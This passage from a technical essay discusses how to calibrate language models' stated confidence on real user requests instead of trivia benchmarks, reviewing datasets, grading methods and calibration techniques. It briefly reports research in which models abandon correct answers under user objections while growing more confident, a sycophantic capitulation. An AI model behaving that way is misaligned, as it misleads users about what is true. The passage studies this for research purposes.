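At three quarters of a word per token, the average WildChat message of 296 tokens would be about 220 English words. The typical message is probably much shorter, because a few very long ones raise the average (the standard deviation is over 1,600 tokens). Long messages often contain pasted text. About two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to edit, translate or otherwise work on text from the user. The main risk in these requests is that the model distorts the user's text, and trivia questions give it no practice at judging that risk.

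Real requests can also be too short to have a single right answer, like "iPhone 15." and "How much are Nikes?", two of OpenAI's example messages. The model has to guess what the user wants, and it may guess wrong even if every fact in its reply is right. A trivia writer would have reworded both messages so that only one answer fit.

Later messages in a conversation often make no sense alone. Chatterji and colleagues give an invented example in which a user asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers and then writes "10 more". A model must consider the first message to judge its reply to the second, so training on isolated questions leaves out part of the task.

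Nearly half of WildChat's messages are in languages other than English, with Chinese at 13% and Russian at 12%. Confidence training on TriviaQA uses only English, so its effect on these users also depends on how well it transfers between languages. Park and colleagues reported such transfer for a model's judgement of whether it knew an answer, but that is a simpler task than giving a calibrated probability.

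Users' questions can also contain false premises. Someone might ask why Einstein failed mathematics at school, when he did well in it. A good reply would correct the mistake, and the model's confidence would then have to apply to the correction. Trivia questions seldom have false premises, because their writers usually know the answers. OpenAI's topic classifier has no category for false premises, so its figures don't show how common they are.

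Categories of requests differ widely in whether an answer key could settle them. Mathematical calculations make up about 3% of ChatGPT messages and usually have one right answer. Programming makes up 4.2%, and running the code can catch many errors. No answer key could settle what to write in a birthday card. Advice falls in between. A reply about changing a flat tyre contains steps that someone could check, but people may reasonably disagree about whether it is complete.

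### Errors, satisfaction and confidence

To measure calibration on real requests, a researcher needs to know whether each reply was right and how confident the model was in it. Tests of factual accuracy show only whether the replies were right. Suppose reviewers check a model's replies to 500 logged questions and find that 50 are wrong. With the same 50 errors, the model's ECE would be zero if it stated 90% confidence every time and 0.09 if it stated 99% every time.

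If the model never hedged and readers took its replies as certain, its ECE would equal its error rate, 0.10, as with Band and colleagues' baseline. An accuracy test on real requests can therefore show how far such a model would mislead a literal reader, but not whether confidence training would help, because that depends on whether the model can distinguish its 50 wrong replies from the 450 correct ones.

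Users' reactions are hard to use in place of an answer key, even though people often complain or rephrase when a reply disappoints them. Chatterji and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify users' satisfaction from the conversation, including the next two messages. Its agreement with the majority view of human judges had a kappa of 0.14, and the average between pairs of judges was 0.20. A smaller model reached 0.83 when classifying whether a message was related to work. The judges saw the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies, partly because assessing a reply can require expert knowledge.

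Even a perfect measure of satisfaction wouldn't show whether an answer was correct. Someone who asks for an email can judge the draft by reading it, but people who ask for a fact usually can't tell whether the answer is right. Chatterji and colleagues found that requests for information or advice got better ratings than requests to produce something. The answers may have been better, or their mistakes may have been harder to notice.

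For privacy reasons, nobody outside OpenAI can grade replies from the ChatGPT sample, and the researchers who analysed it agreed not to read them. WildChat has no such restriction, but 76% of its conversations are with versions of GPT-3.5. To test a current model, a researcher would have to give it the logged requests and grade the new replies. This works well enough for a first message, but later messages respond to what the old model wrote and may not fit the new model's reply.

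### When the user objects

About 41% of WildChat conversations go beyond one exchange. A model that is well calibrated in its first answer may not stay well calibrated, especially if the user disputes that answer. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

The conversations come from existing datasets, and no users took part. Each starts with a question from TriviaQA, SciQ or Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. The model has to answer in one to four words. A program then sends an objection chosen at random from a prepared list. Some objections are mild ("That doesn't sound right to me"), some are rude, and some propose another answer. The conversation ends when the model changes its answer, or after five turns.

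Zhang and colleagues calculated the ECE separately for each turn. They compared several measures of confidence, including the average probability of the words in the answer and the confidence the model states when asked. They also developed a trained measure called MTCal. The table gives the ECE for the first answer and for the answer after one objection.

| Model and dataset | Word probability | Stated confidence | MTCal |
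|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.06 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.02 |
| Llama, SciQ | 0.07 → 0.22 | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.24 → 0.35 | 0.42 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.24 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.08 → 0.03 |
| Qwen, SciQ | 0.12 → 0.24 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.34 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.46 | 0.06 → 0.03 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.10 → 0.15 | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
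| Gemma, SciQ | 0.15 → 0.21 | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.02 |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 0.22 → 0.26 | 0.48 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.02 |

A single objection made the two untrained measures worse in 17 of 18 cases. Llama changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and it was often more confident afterwards. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

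Another of their tests suggests that much of this overconfidence arises because the objection itself raises the probability the model assigns to its new answer. They recalculated the word probability of each later answer from the original question alone. This lowered Llama's ECE on TriviaQA after one objection from 0.26 to 0.08, and the ECE stayed below 0.10 through the fifth turn. The recalculation removes most of the damage to Llama's calibration without any training, but it helps the other two models less, and Qwen's ECE is still about 0.25.

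MTCal is a probe that produces a confidence score from the model's internal state. For each turn, Zhang and colleagues sort the training answers into bands by word probability, and the probe learns to predict how often the answers in each band were right. In one example, the model answers "Henry IV" to a question about the first king of the House of Lancaster, with a confidence of 0.65. Its confidence rises to 0.75 as it repeats the answer through two objections, then drops to 0.44 when it changes its answer to someone else.

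Training the probe separately for each turn mattered. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on accuracy rates calculated over all turns together. For Llama on TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.08 over all conversations but 0.21 after the first objection. As with groups in multicalibration, a good average over all turns can hide large errors at one turn.

MTCal's confidence is well calibrated but not always very informative. With MTCal, Llama's Brier scores over all turns were 0.20 on TriviaQA, 0.21 on SciQ and 0.23 on Natural Questions, while a model that always stated 50% would score 0.25. Gemma's own stated confidence on SciQ had a better Brier score than MTCal's (0.11 compared with 0.12), even though its ECE was higher.

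### From trivia to Google searches

Natural Questions is the closest of these datasets to real use, because its questions are real searches by people who presumably wanted to know the answers. Before any training, all three models' word probabilities were worse calibrated on it than on TriviaQA or SciQ. For Llama's first answers, the ECE was 0.24 on Natural Questions and 0.06 on TriviaQA.

Zhang and colleagues also trained MTCal on just 800 questions, all from TriviaQA, and tested it on the other two datasets. They report that changing the dataset made only a marginal difference, and that MTCal still did much better than Platt scaling. This suggests that confidence learned from quiz questions can carry over to questions from people who want to know the answer.

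These were still only searches with short, known answers. Band, Steyvers, Damani, Finlay and their colleagues didn't measure calibration on an unfiltered sample of chatbot requests. Natural Questions comes closer to one than any of their test sets, but it has no pasted documents, requests for advice or follow-up questions.

The scripted objections also follow every answer, right or wrong, so they are no evidence that the model has made a mistake. Real users sometimes know enough to spot an error, so they probably object more often when the answer is wrong.

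Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 answers right and always keeps its answer when someone objects. If a program objects to all 1,000 in scripted conversations, 70% of the disputed answers are right. But suppose real users object to 10% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. They dispute 70 right answers and 150 wrong ones, so only 32% of the disputed answers are right. A model that had learned from the scripted conversations to report 70% confidence after an objection would be overconfident by 38 percentage points. To correct this, a developer would need to know how often real users object to right and wrong answers, which scripted conversations can't show.

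## How to build a more representative set of questions

Band and colleagues suggested a more representative dataset but didn't say how to build one. A developer with access to conversation logs could build one by deciding what the set should represent, sampling queries, writing checkable questions about them, and grading enough of the model's answers. A bad choice at any step can make the set unrepresentative. Other methods skip some of this work, but researchers have tested them mostly on benchmarks.

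### Step 1: decide what the set should represent

Suppose that in one week ten programmers send a service 50 coding queries each, 80 people send five general-knowledge questions each, and ten people send ten medical questions each. A developer who wants a set of 1,000 questions could weight every query equally, weight every person equally, or weight queries by the harm a wrong answer would do. In the table, a wrong medical answer counts as ten times as harmful as any other. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that gets 90% of coding questions, 80% of general-knowledge questions and 50% of medical questions right.

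| Weighting | Coding | General knowledge | Medical | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per query | 500 | 400 | 100 | 82% |
| Equal weight per person | 100 | 800 | 100 | 78% |
| By cost of a mistake | 263 | 211 | 526 | 67% |

If this model always states 80% confidence, its calibration error is 2 points with either of the equal weightings and 13 points with the cost weighting.

Weighting by query suits a developer who wants to know how well the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy across all traffic. But a few heavy users can dominate the set. *InitGen* (2026) describes this problem in an assistant that suggests queries to users. Very active users supplied more records and stronger click signals, so their feedback had too much influence on training. A weight that corrected for activity raised the click rate from 1.06% to 1.12%, mostly among users who had rarely clicked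 before. The gain is small and concerns clicks, not calibration, but any query log has the same imbalance.

Weighting questions by the harm a wrong answer could do best fits the purpose of stated confidence, which is to help people decide when to rely on an answer. But someone has to estimate that harm, and the factor of ten in the example is a guess. That factor also puts more than half the weight on 100 medical queries from ten people, so one unusual person could noticeably change the result.

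A developer can sample each type of query separately and record each query's type, how many queries its sender wrote, and roughly how much a wrong answer would matter. This is safer than settling on one weighting at the start, because anyone can then recompute the results under another. Confidence that is right within each type stays right under all three weightings, so results by type are more useful than a single average.

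### Step 2: sample queries from logs

Outside graders can read real queries only if the people who wrote them agree. Asking for consent makes the set self-selected, as WildChat's large share of writing requests suggests. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compared the topics of several collections with those of queries found on the web. Collections from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models, had a higher share of technical queries. ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations, matched the web queries most closely. Ni and colleagues attribute this match to ChatGPT's much larger user base, though users also choose which conversations to share.

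A developer can correct part of this bias by weighting queries to match published totals. Requests for information are about 3.4 times as common among ChatGPT messages as in WildChat's sample, so each one from WildChat would get a weight of 3.4. With weights like this, 1,000 WildChat queries give an estimate about as precise as 720 unweighted queries would. However, the two collections' categories match only roughly, and weighting can't recover conversations that people deleted or declined to share.

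Privacy may require more than removing names, because a detailed account of an illness can identify someone. *MiroEval* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, bases 65 of its 100 queries on real ones from a closed trial, rewritten to protect privacy. But rewriting can also make a query easier to answer by correcting spelling, supplying missing context and resolving ambiguity. A company could check for this by running its model internally on both versions and comparing accuracy and confidence.

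Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, used WildChat to train a model that imitates users. Removing near-duplicates reduced the English conversations from 478,498 to 384,336. But for a set meant to represent queries, the developer should remove only repeats from the same person, such as automated messages, because a question that a thousand people ask should count a thousand times.

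Naous and colleagues also put all of a user's conversations into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a model could do well on the test by learning the habits of particular users. Taking the test queries from a later month would also show whether a model stays calibrated when what people ask changes.

### Step 3: write questions that someone can check

Band and colleagues started with a trivia question and had Claude turn it into a request for a paragraph. A developer who uses logs of user requests already has the request and needs a question that the user may later face and that has a known answer.

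Suppose someone writes, "driving munich to venice in july with the kids, anything we should know?" Before reaching the border, the driver must decide whether to buy a toll sticker for the Austrian motorways. A question writer could ask whether a private car needs one, and official sources confirm that it does. The model answers the original message. A reader forecasts "yes" or "no" from the reply, and the forecast determines the reward, as in Band and colleagues' method. If the reply never mentions tolls, the reader can only guess, and the model scores badly for leaving out something the driver needed.

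The question writer shouldn't see the model's reply, or the questions will tend to cover what the reply mentions. Each question must also include any detail that changes the answer, such as the country or the date. Otherwise the answer depends on the original message, and Band and colleagues' guarantee about decisions no longer applies. The writer should also balance "yes" and "no" answers, because if most correct answers are "yes", a reader can score well by always leaning towards "yes".

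The main risk is that the questions come from the writer's imagination. Human writers may prefer questions with neat answers, and a language model may write questions close to trivia. A developer could ask some consenting users, a week after they used its model, what they had to decide and what they wished they had known. The answers would be incomplete but would give direct evidence of the questions people go on to face.

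Many queries will still not yield a question with a checkable answer. If a developer samples 1,000 queries, keeps the 400 that are checkable and finds that the model gets 90% of them right, its accuracy on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 36% to 96%, depending on how it does on the other 600. The 400 represent only checkable queries, so the developer should report what share of each type of query was left out. Three kinds of grading can reduce the share left out.

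A grader can grade explanations and summaries by checking each factual claim, as Claude did with the biographies. But this gives a wrong date in an anecdote the same weight as a wrong dose of medicine, unless the grader rates how much each claim matters. The method also ignores omissions and favours vague claims.

Experts can grade much of the professional advice that models give. Naous and colleagues say that working with experts remains necessary in fields such as law and science, even when simulated users are available. When experts disagree, the developer can record the share who accept the reply instead of forcing a verdict. If seven out of ten accept it, the developer records 0.7, and the expected Brier score is still best when the model states 70%. The stated confidence then means the chance that an expert would accept the reply, and users should know that.

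Other questions have answers that only become known later, such as whether a visa will arrive before a flight or whether a parliament will pass a bill, so a model can't have memorised them during training. Public outcomes are easy to check, but those known within a few months are often elections, matches and prices, which are a small part of what people ask about. For private outcomes, users have to report back, and they may be more likely to do so when something has gone wrong.

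A representative set would include requests with no right answer, such as what to write in a birthday card, but only to test whether the model avoids giving a confidence percentage for them.

### Step 4: allow for grading errors

Suppose a grader passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. If the model's true accuracy is a, the grader will measure

$$m=0.95a+0.10(1-a)=0.10+0.85a.$$

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
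|---|---|
| 5% | 14.25% |
| 30% | 35.5% |
| 60% | 61% |
| 90% | 86.5% |

The errors nearly cancel at 60% but not at the extremes. A perfectly calibrated model would look underconfident when it states 30% and overconfident when it states 90%. A model trained on these grades would learn to state about 14% for answers that are right only 5% of the time. This would add to the overconfidence that reward-trained models already show on obscure questions.

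A developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. If the grader passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and m is the fraction of all answers it passes, the true accuracy is (m − 0.10)/0.85. Experts can estimate the error rates by regrading a sample. With 200 answers that they judge wrong, they can measure a 10% pass rate to within about 4 percentage points. The correction assumes that the error rates are the same for all kinds of answers, but an automatic grader may accept wrong answers more readily when they sound confident or when it would make the same mistake as the model. The experts should therefore regrade answers of every type and at every level of confidence.

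### Step 5: grade enough answers

For a 95% margin of error d around an accuracy p, the usual formula for the number of graded answers is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

At 70% accuracy, a single confidence bin needs about 323 answers for a margin of error of 5 percentage points, or 81 for a margin of 10. Ten bins with the 5-point margin need about 3,200 answers. Reporting five types of query separately brings the total to about 16,000.

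Correcting for the grader in the last example magnifies random error, which raises the number of answers needed per bin from 323 to about 450. Answers to several questions about the same reply also tend to be right or wrong together. With five questions per reply and a correlation of 0.3 between their answers, a developer needs 2.2 times the original 323, or about 710 per bin.

Using too few answers also biases the ECE upwards, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as calibration error. At 70% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.07 with 30 answers per bin and about 0.02 with 323. A developer with a small test set should therefore use fewer bins and compare the ECE with what chance alone would produce.

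Most of the grading in this procedure would be for the test set, since a few thousand graded answers were enough to get most of the benefit of training in Kapoor and colleagues' experiments.

### Matching existing questions to real queries

The easiest way to avoid grading is to find existing benchmark questions that resemble real queries, since these already have answers. Ni and colleagues trained a language model to recognise user queries in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and found about two million. They turned each query and each benchmark question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then matched each sampled query with the most similar question from a pool of benchmarks. This produced a set of 4,000 questions, called MixEval, and a harder subset of 1,000.

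Ni and colleagues tested whether MixEval ranks models in the same order as Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two replies. The rank correlation was 0.93 for the full set and 0.96 for the hard one, higher than for any other benchmark they compared. When they drew questions at random from each benchmark, in the same proportions as in MixEval, the correlation was much lower and hardly better than with equal proportions. The choice of individual questions therefore matters, not just the ratio in which the datasets are mixed.

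This is good evidence about how models rank but little evidence about calibration, because two models can be ranked correctly even when both overstate their confidence by 30 points.

The questions also keep their original form. TriviaQA supplies 31.2% of MixEval, and MMLU 21.4%. The average question has 23 tokens, compared with 296 for a message in WildChat. The method also returns the nearest available question even if it isn't a close match. It may match a request for help wording a complaint to an airline with a trivia question about airlines. A developer could discard matches below a minimum similarity, but would then have no questions for the queries that differ most from the benchmarks.

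Matching questions to real queries by topic doesn't guarantee the right difficulty. Ni and colleagues found that BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from Google searches, overlaps well with real queries in topic, but its model rankings had a correlation of only 0.37 with Chatbot Arena's. GSM8K covers only school mathematics, yet its correlation was 0.78. They suggest that other features, including difficulty, also matter.

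*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) proposes a way to match difficulty directly. Each question gets an estimated difficulty between 0 and 1, and the developer specifies a target distribution. A simple algorithm then selects a set of questions whose difficulties come closest to that distribution. If a tenth of real queries are very hard, about a tenth of the selected questions will be too. For confidence training, the relevant difficulty is how often the model itself fails, and estimating its distribution on real queries requires grading some of the model's answers to them.

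Other tools extend the matching approach. *MixEval-X* (2024) uses the same search for web queries to build tests with images and other media. *BenchBrowser* (2026) retrieves benchmark questions that match a developer's description of what to test. It worked better for topics and skills than for applications, possibly because descriptions of applications depend more on context. This is a limitation because a developer choosing stand-ins for real requests would want to describe applications more than topics or skills.

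Matching has a clear advantage over logs because it is easy to repeat. Ni and colleagues can produce a new version within a minute, and five models' scores varied little across five versions. A developer could therefore update a matched set every month as people's requests change.

### Simulated users

A language model can play the user and make a request as a person might, over several messages. If the task comes from a benchmark, the answer key still applies. Simulation changes how the question is asked, but it doesn't change the subject or make the underlying problem more typical.

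The usual way to simulate users is to tell an assistant model to act as one. Naous and colleagues instead trained an 8B model, UserLM, on real users' messages from WildChat. In one test, simulated users brought 65 mathematics and programming tasks to GPT-4o, with ten conversations per task. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. If the lower figure is closer to reality, a model calibrated on the easier conversations would be overconfident by about 17 points.

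UserLM's messages were more like real ones in several ways. Their vocabulary was about as varied as people's, and UserLM was far better at predicting when a real user would end the conversation. But GPT-4o's lower score alone doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic, because no real users attempted the 65 tasks. UserLM often added demands that weren't in the original task, such as a particular name for a function, so some of GPT-4o's failures may come from a harder task rather than a more natural conversation.

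Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. In their study, 451 participants took the customer's role in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and 31 simulators then took the same role. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. The simulators gave too much information at the start and seldom objected to the assistant's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this inflates the assistant's success rate.

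The size of that distortion depends on the simulator. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the assistant's success rates with simulated and human customers. The average gap was 9.6 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 points for the newer GPT-5.1, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people. The best simulators produce average success rates close to those with human customers, even though they behave differently. The participants were acting out written instructions, so people with real bookings to change might differ further from the simulators.

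Simulated users would be most useful for training on ambiguous requests, information that users give bit by bit, and follow-up messages. Before relying on them, a developer should compare them with a sample of real conversations. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) does this by sorting real and simulated user behaviour into clusters and comparing how common each cluster is in each.

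### Adjusting confidence without an answer key

Logged queries without answers can still help. A developer can use them to adjust the model's confidence directly or to reweight the training data, though reweighting doesn't add kinds of question that the data lacks.

*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) predicts how much to sharpen or flatten a model's probabilities on a new task that has no answers. A small network, trained on other tasks that do have answers, takes the model's internal features for each question and outputs a temperature. The task's temperature is the average over all its questions.

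Shen and colleagues tested Thermometer on each of MMLU's 57 subjects after training it on the other 56. For Llama 2 Chat 7B, the average ECE fell from 0.260 to 0.078. A single temperature fitted to the other subjects gave 0.119, and one fitted with the subject's own answers gave 0.062. Thermometer therefore closed most of the gap between the two without using the subject's answers. On six datasets with free-form answers, where the model judged whether its own answer was right, the gain over a temperature fitted to other data was much smaller (an ECE of 0.065 compared with 0.071).

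Thermometer beat a temperature fitted to graded answers from the target task only when there were fewer than about 30 of them, so a developer who can grade 30 real replies of a given type may do just as well with ordinary temperature scaling. Thermometer is more useful when a service handles hundreds of types and can't grade them all. It also needs queries sorted into tasks, which someone would have to do for chat logs, though not for benchmarks. Because it applies one temperature to a whole task, it mostly corrects the level of confidence and does little to improve the ranking of answers by confidence.

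Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, adjust the model itself while it is in use. When their method, SECL, detects a change in the kind of question, it has the model judge, for each of the next 50 questions, how likely its answer is to be true compared with several alternatives. If this judgement differs clearly from the confidence the model stated, a small update moves the stated confidence towards the judgement. The table shows the results on 2,000 questions from four benchmarks.

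| Model | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 → 0.050 | 0.510 → 0.587 | 0.292 → 0.241 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 → 0.083 | 0.684 → 0.643 | 0.258 → 0.222 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 → 0.056 | 0.558 → 0.548 | 0.314 → 0.254 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 → 0.110 | 0.600 → 0.521 | 0.275 → 0.251 |

SECL reduced the ECE by 56–78%, but the AUROC also fell in three of the four models. The Brier scores afterwards were close to 0.25, the score for always stating 50%. SECL therefore removed most of the overconfidence without making the percentages much more informative.

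The method also requires the model's self-assessment to be better calibrated than its stated confidence. For Qwen2.5 3B it wasn't, and SECL produced no improvement. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the self-assessment with agreement among ten sampled answers, Llama 3.2 3B's ECE rose to 0.432, far worse than before training. A developer can't predict these outcomes without grading some answers. The models received the benchmarks one after another in blocks of 500, whereas a chat service receives all kinds of questions mixed together.

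In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) use agreement as the training target and get better results. The model answers each unlabelled question 32 times. It earns one reward for giving the most common answer and another for stating a confidence close to the share of samples that agree with its answer. Training on its own agreement could make the model's answers increasingly uniform and the model increasingly certain, so *TTCL* takes the targets from a slowly updated record of earlier samples.

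In their most relevant test, they started with Qwen3-8B after RLCR training on mathematics and adapted it to each of five sets of factual questions without using the answers.

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 12.6% → 15.0% | 0.730 → 0.290 | 0.658 → 0.863 |
| SimpleQA | 2.8% → 3.9% | 0.768 → 0.270 | 0.591 → 0.712 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 18.2% → 20.8% | 0.640 → 0.225 | 0.676 → 0.771 |
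| HotpotQA | 14.1% → 18.4% | 0.633 → 0.292 | 0.696 → 0.772 |
| TriviaQA | 25.7% → 29.3% | 0.599 → 0.426 | 0.691 → 0.823 |

The large improvement in AUROC means the model became much better at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be correct, but its stated confidence is still poorly calibrated. A model that always stated 0% confidence would have an ECE equal to its accuracy, which is lower than the adapted model's ECE on all five sets.

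Agreement probably helped here and hurt in Hedna and colleagues' test because the starting points differed. A model with an ECE of 0.73 can improve a great deal even by copying an overconfident signal, while one with an ECE of 0.17 can easily get worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is close to the ideal one when agreement is close to the true chance of being right, but measuring that gap requires an answer key. They also adapted and tested the model on the same benchmark each time, so the results don't show how well the adapted confidence would work on later queries.

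*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested another method that doesn't use labels on data that differed from its calibration set. When the language of the questions changed, the method's average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's token probabilities. According to the paper, such a shift voids the method's formal guarantee.

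These methods suit requests with short answers, where it is easy to list alternatives or count agreement. They can adapt a model to the subjects and difficulty of real queries, but they miss wrong answers that the model gives consistently and also rates as true.

### A direct test of the training questions

A fair comparison would train copies of the same model on three sets of equal size, say 5,000 questions each. The first would come from TriviaQA, the second would contain existing questions matched to a sample of real queries, and the third would contain questions derived from those queries by the steps above. A fourth set would contain TriviaQA questions selected so that the model gets the same share right as on the third set. If training on the fourth set worked as well as training on the third, difficulty would explain any advantage the third set had over the first, and subject and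 form would matter little.

The developer would test all versions on the same held-out queries, from different users and a later month. An unmodified copy of the model should write the replies. Each trained version would then only state the probability that a reply gives the right answer to the derived question, with missing answers counting as wrong. The developer would grade each reply only once, and differences in accuracy couldn't distort the comparison. Testing models that write their confidence into the text would take more work, because each version's replies would need separate grading.

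The developer would report ECE and AUROC separately for short factual questions, explanations, advice, work on the user's own text, and follow-up messages. With five confidence bins per type and 323 answers per bin, the test needs about 8,100 graded answers. That is also enough to measure each type's AUROC to within about 0.02, if about 70% of the answers are right and the AUROC is near 0.75. The developer would report each result next to that of a model that always gives its training accuracy as its confidence.

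The developer should then adjust each version's confidence using another 300 graded answers to real queries and measure the ECE again. If the TriviaQA version's ECE catches up and its AUROC was already as high, a small graded sample can make up for unrepresentative training questions. If its AUROC stays lower on advice but not on short facts, the developer needs real queries for advice but can keep using trivia for facts. Repeating the test with a second model and several random starts would show whether the differences come from the questions or from chance.
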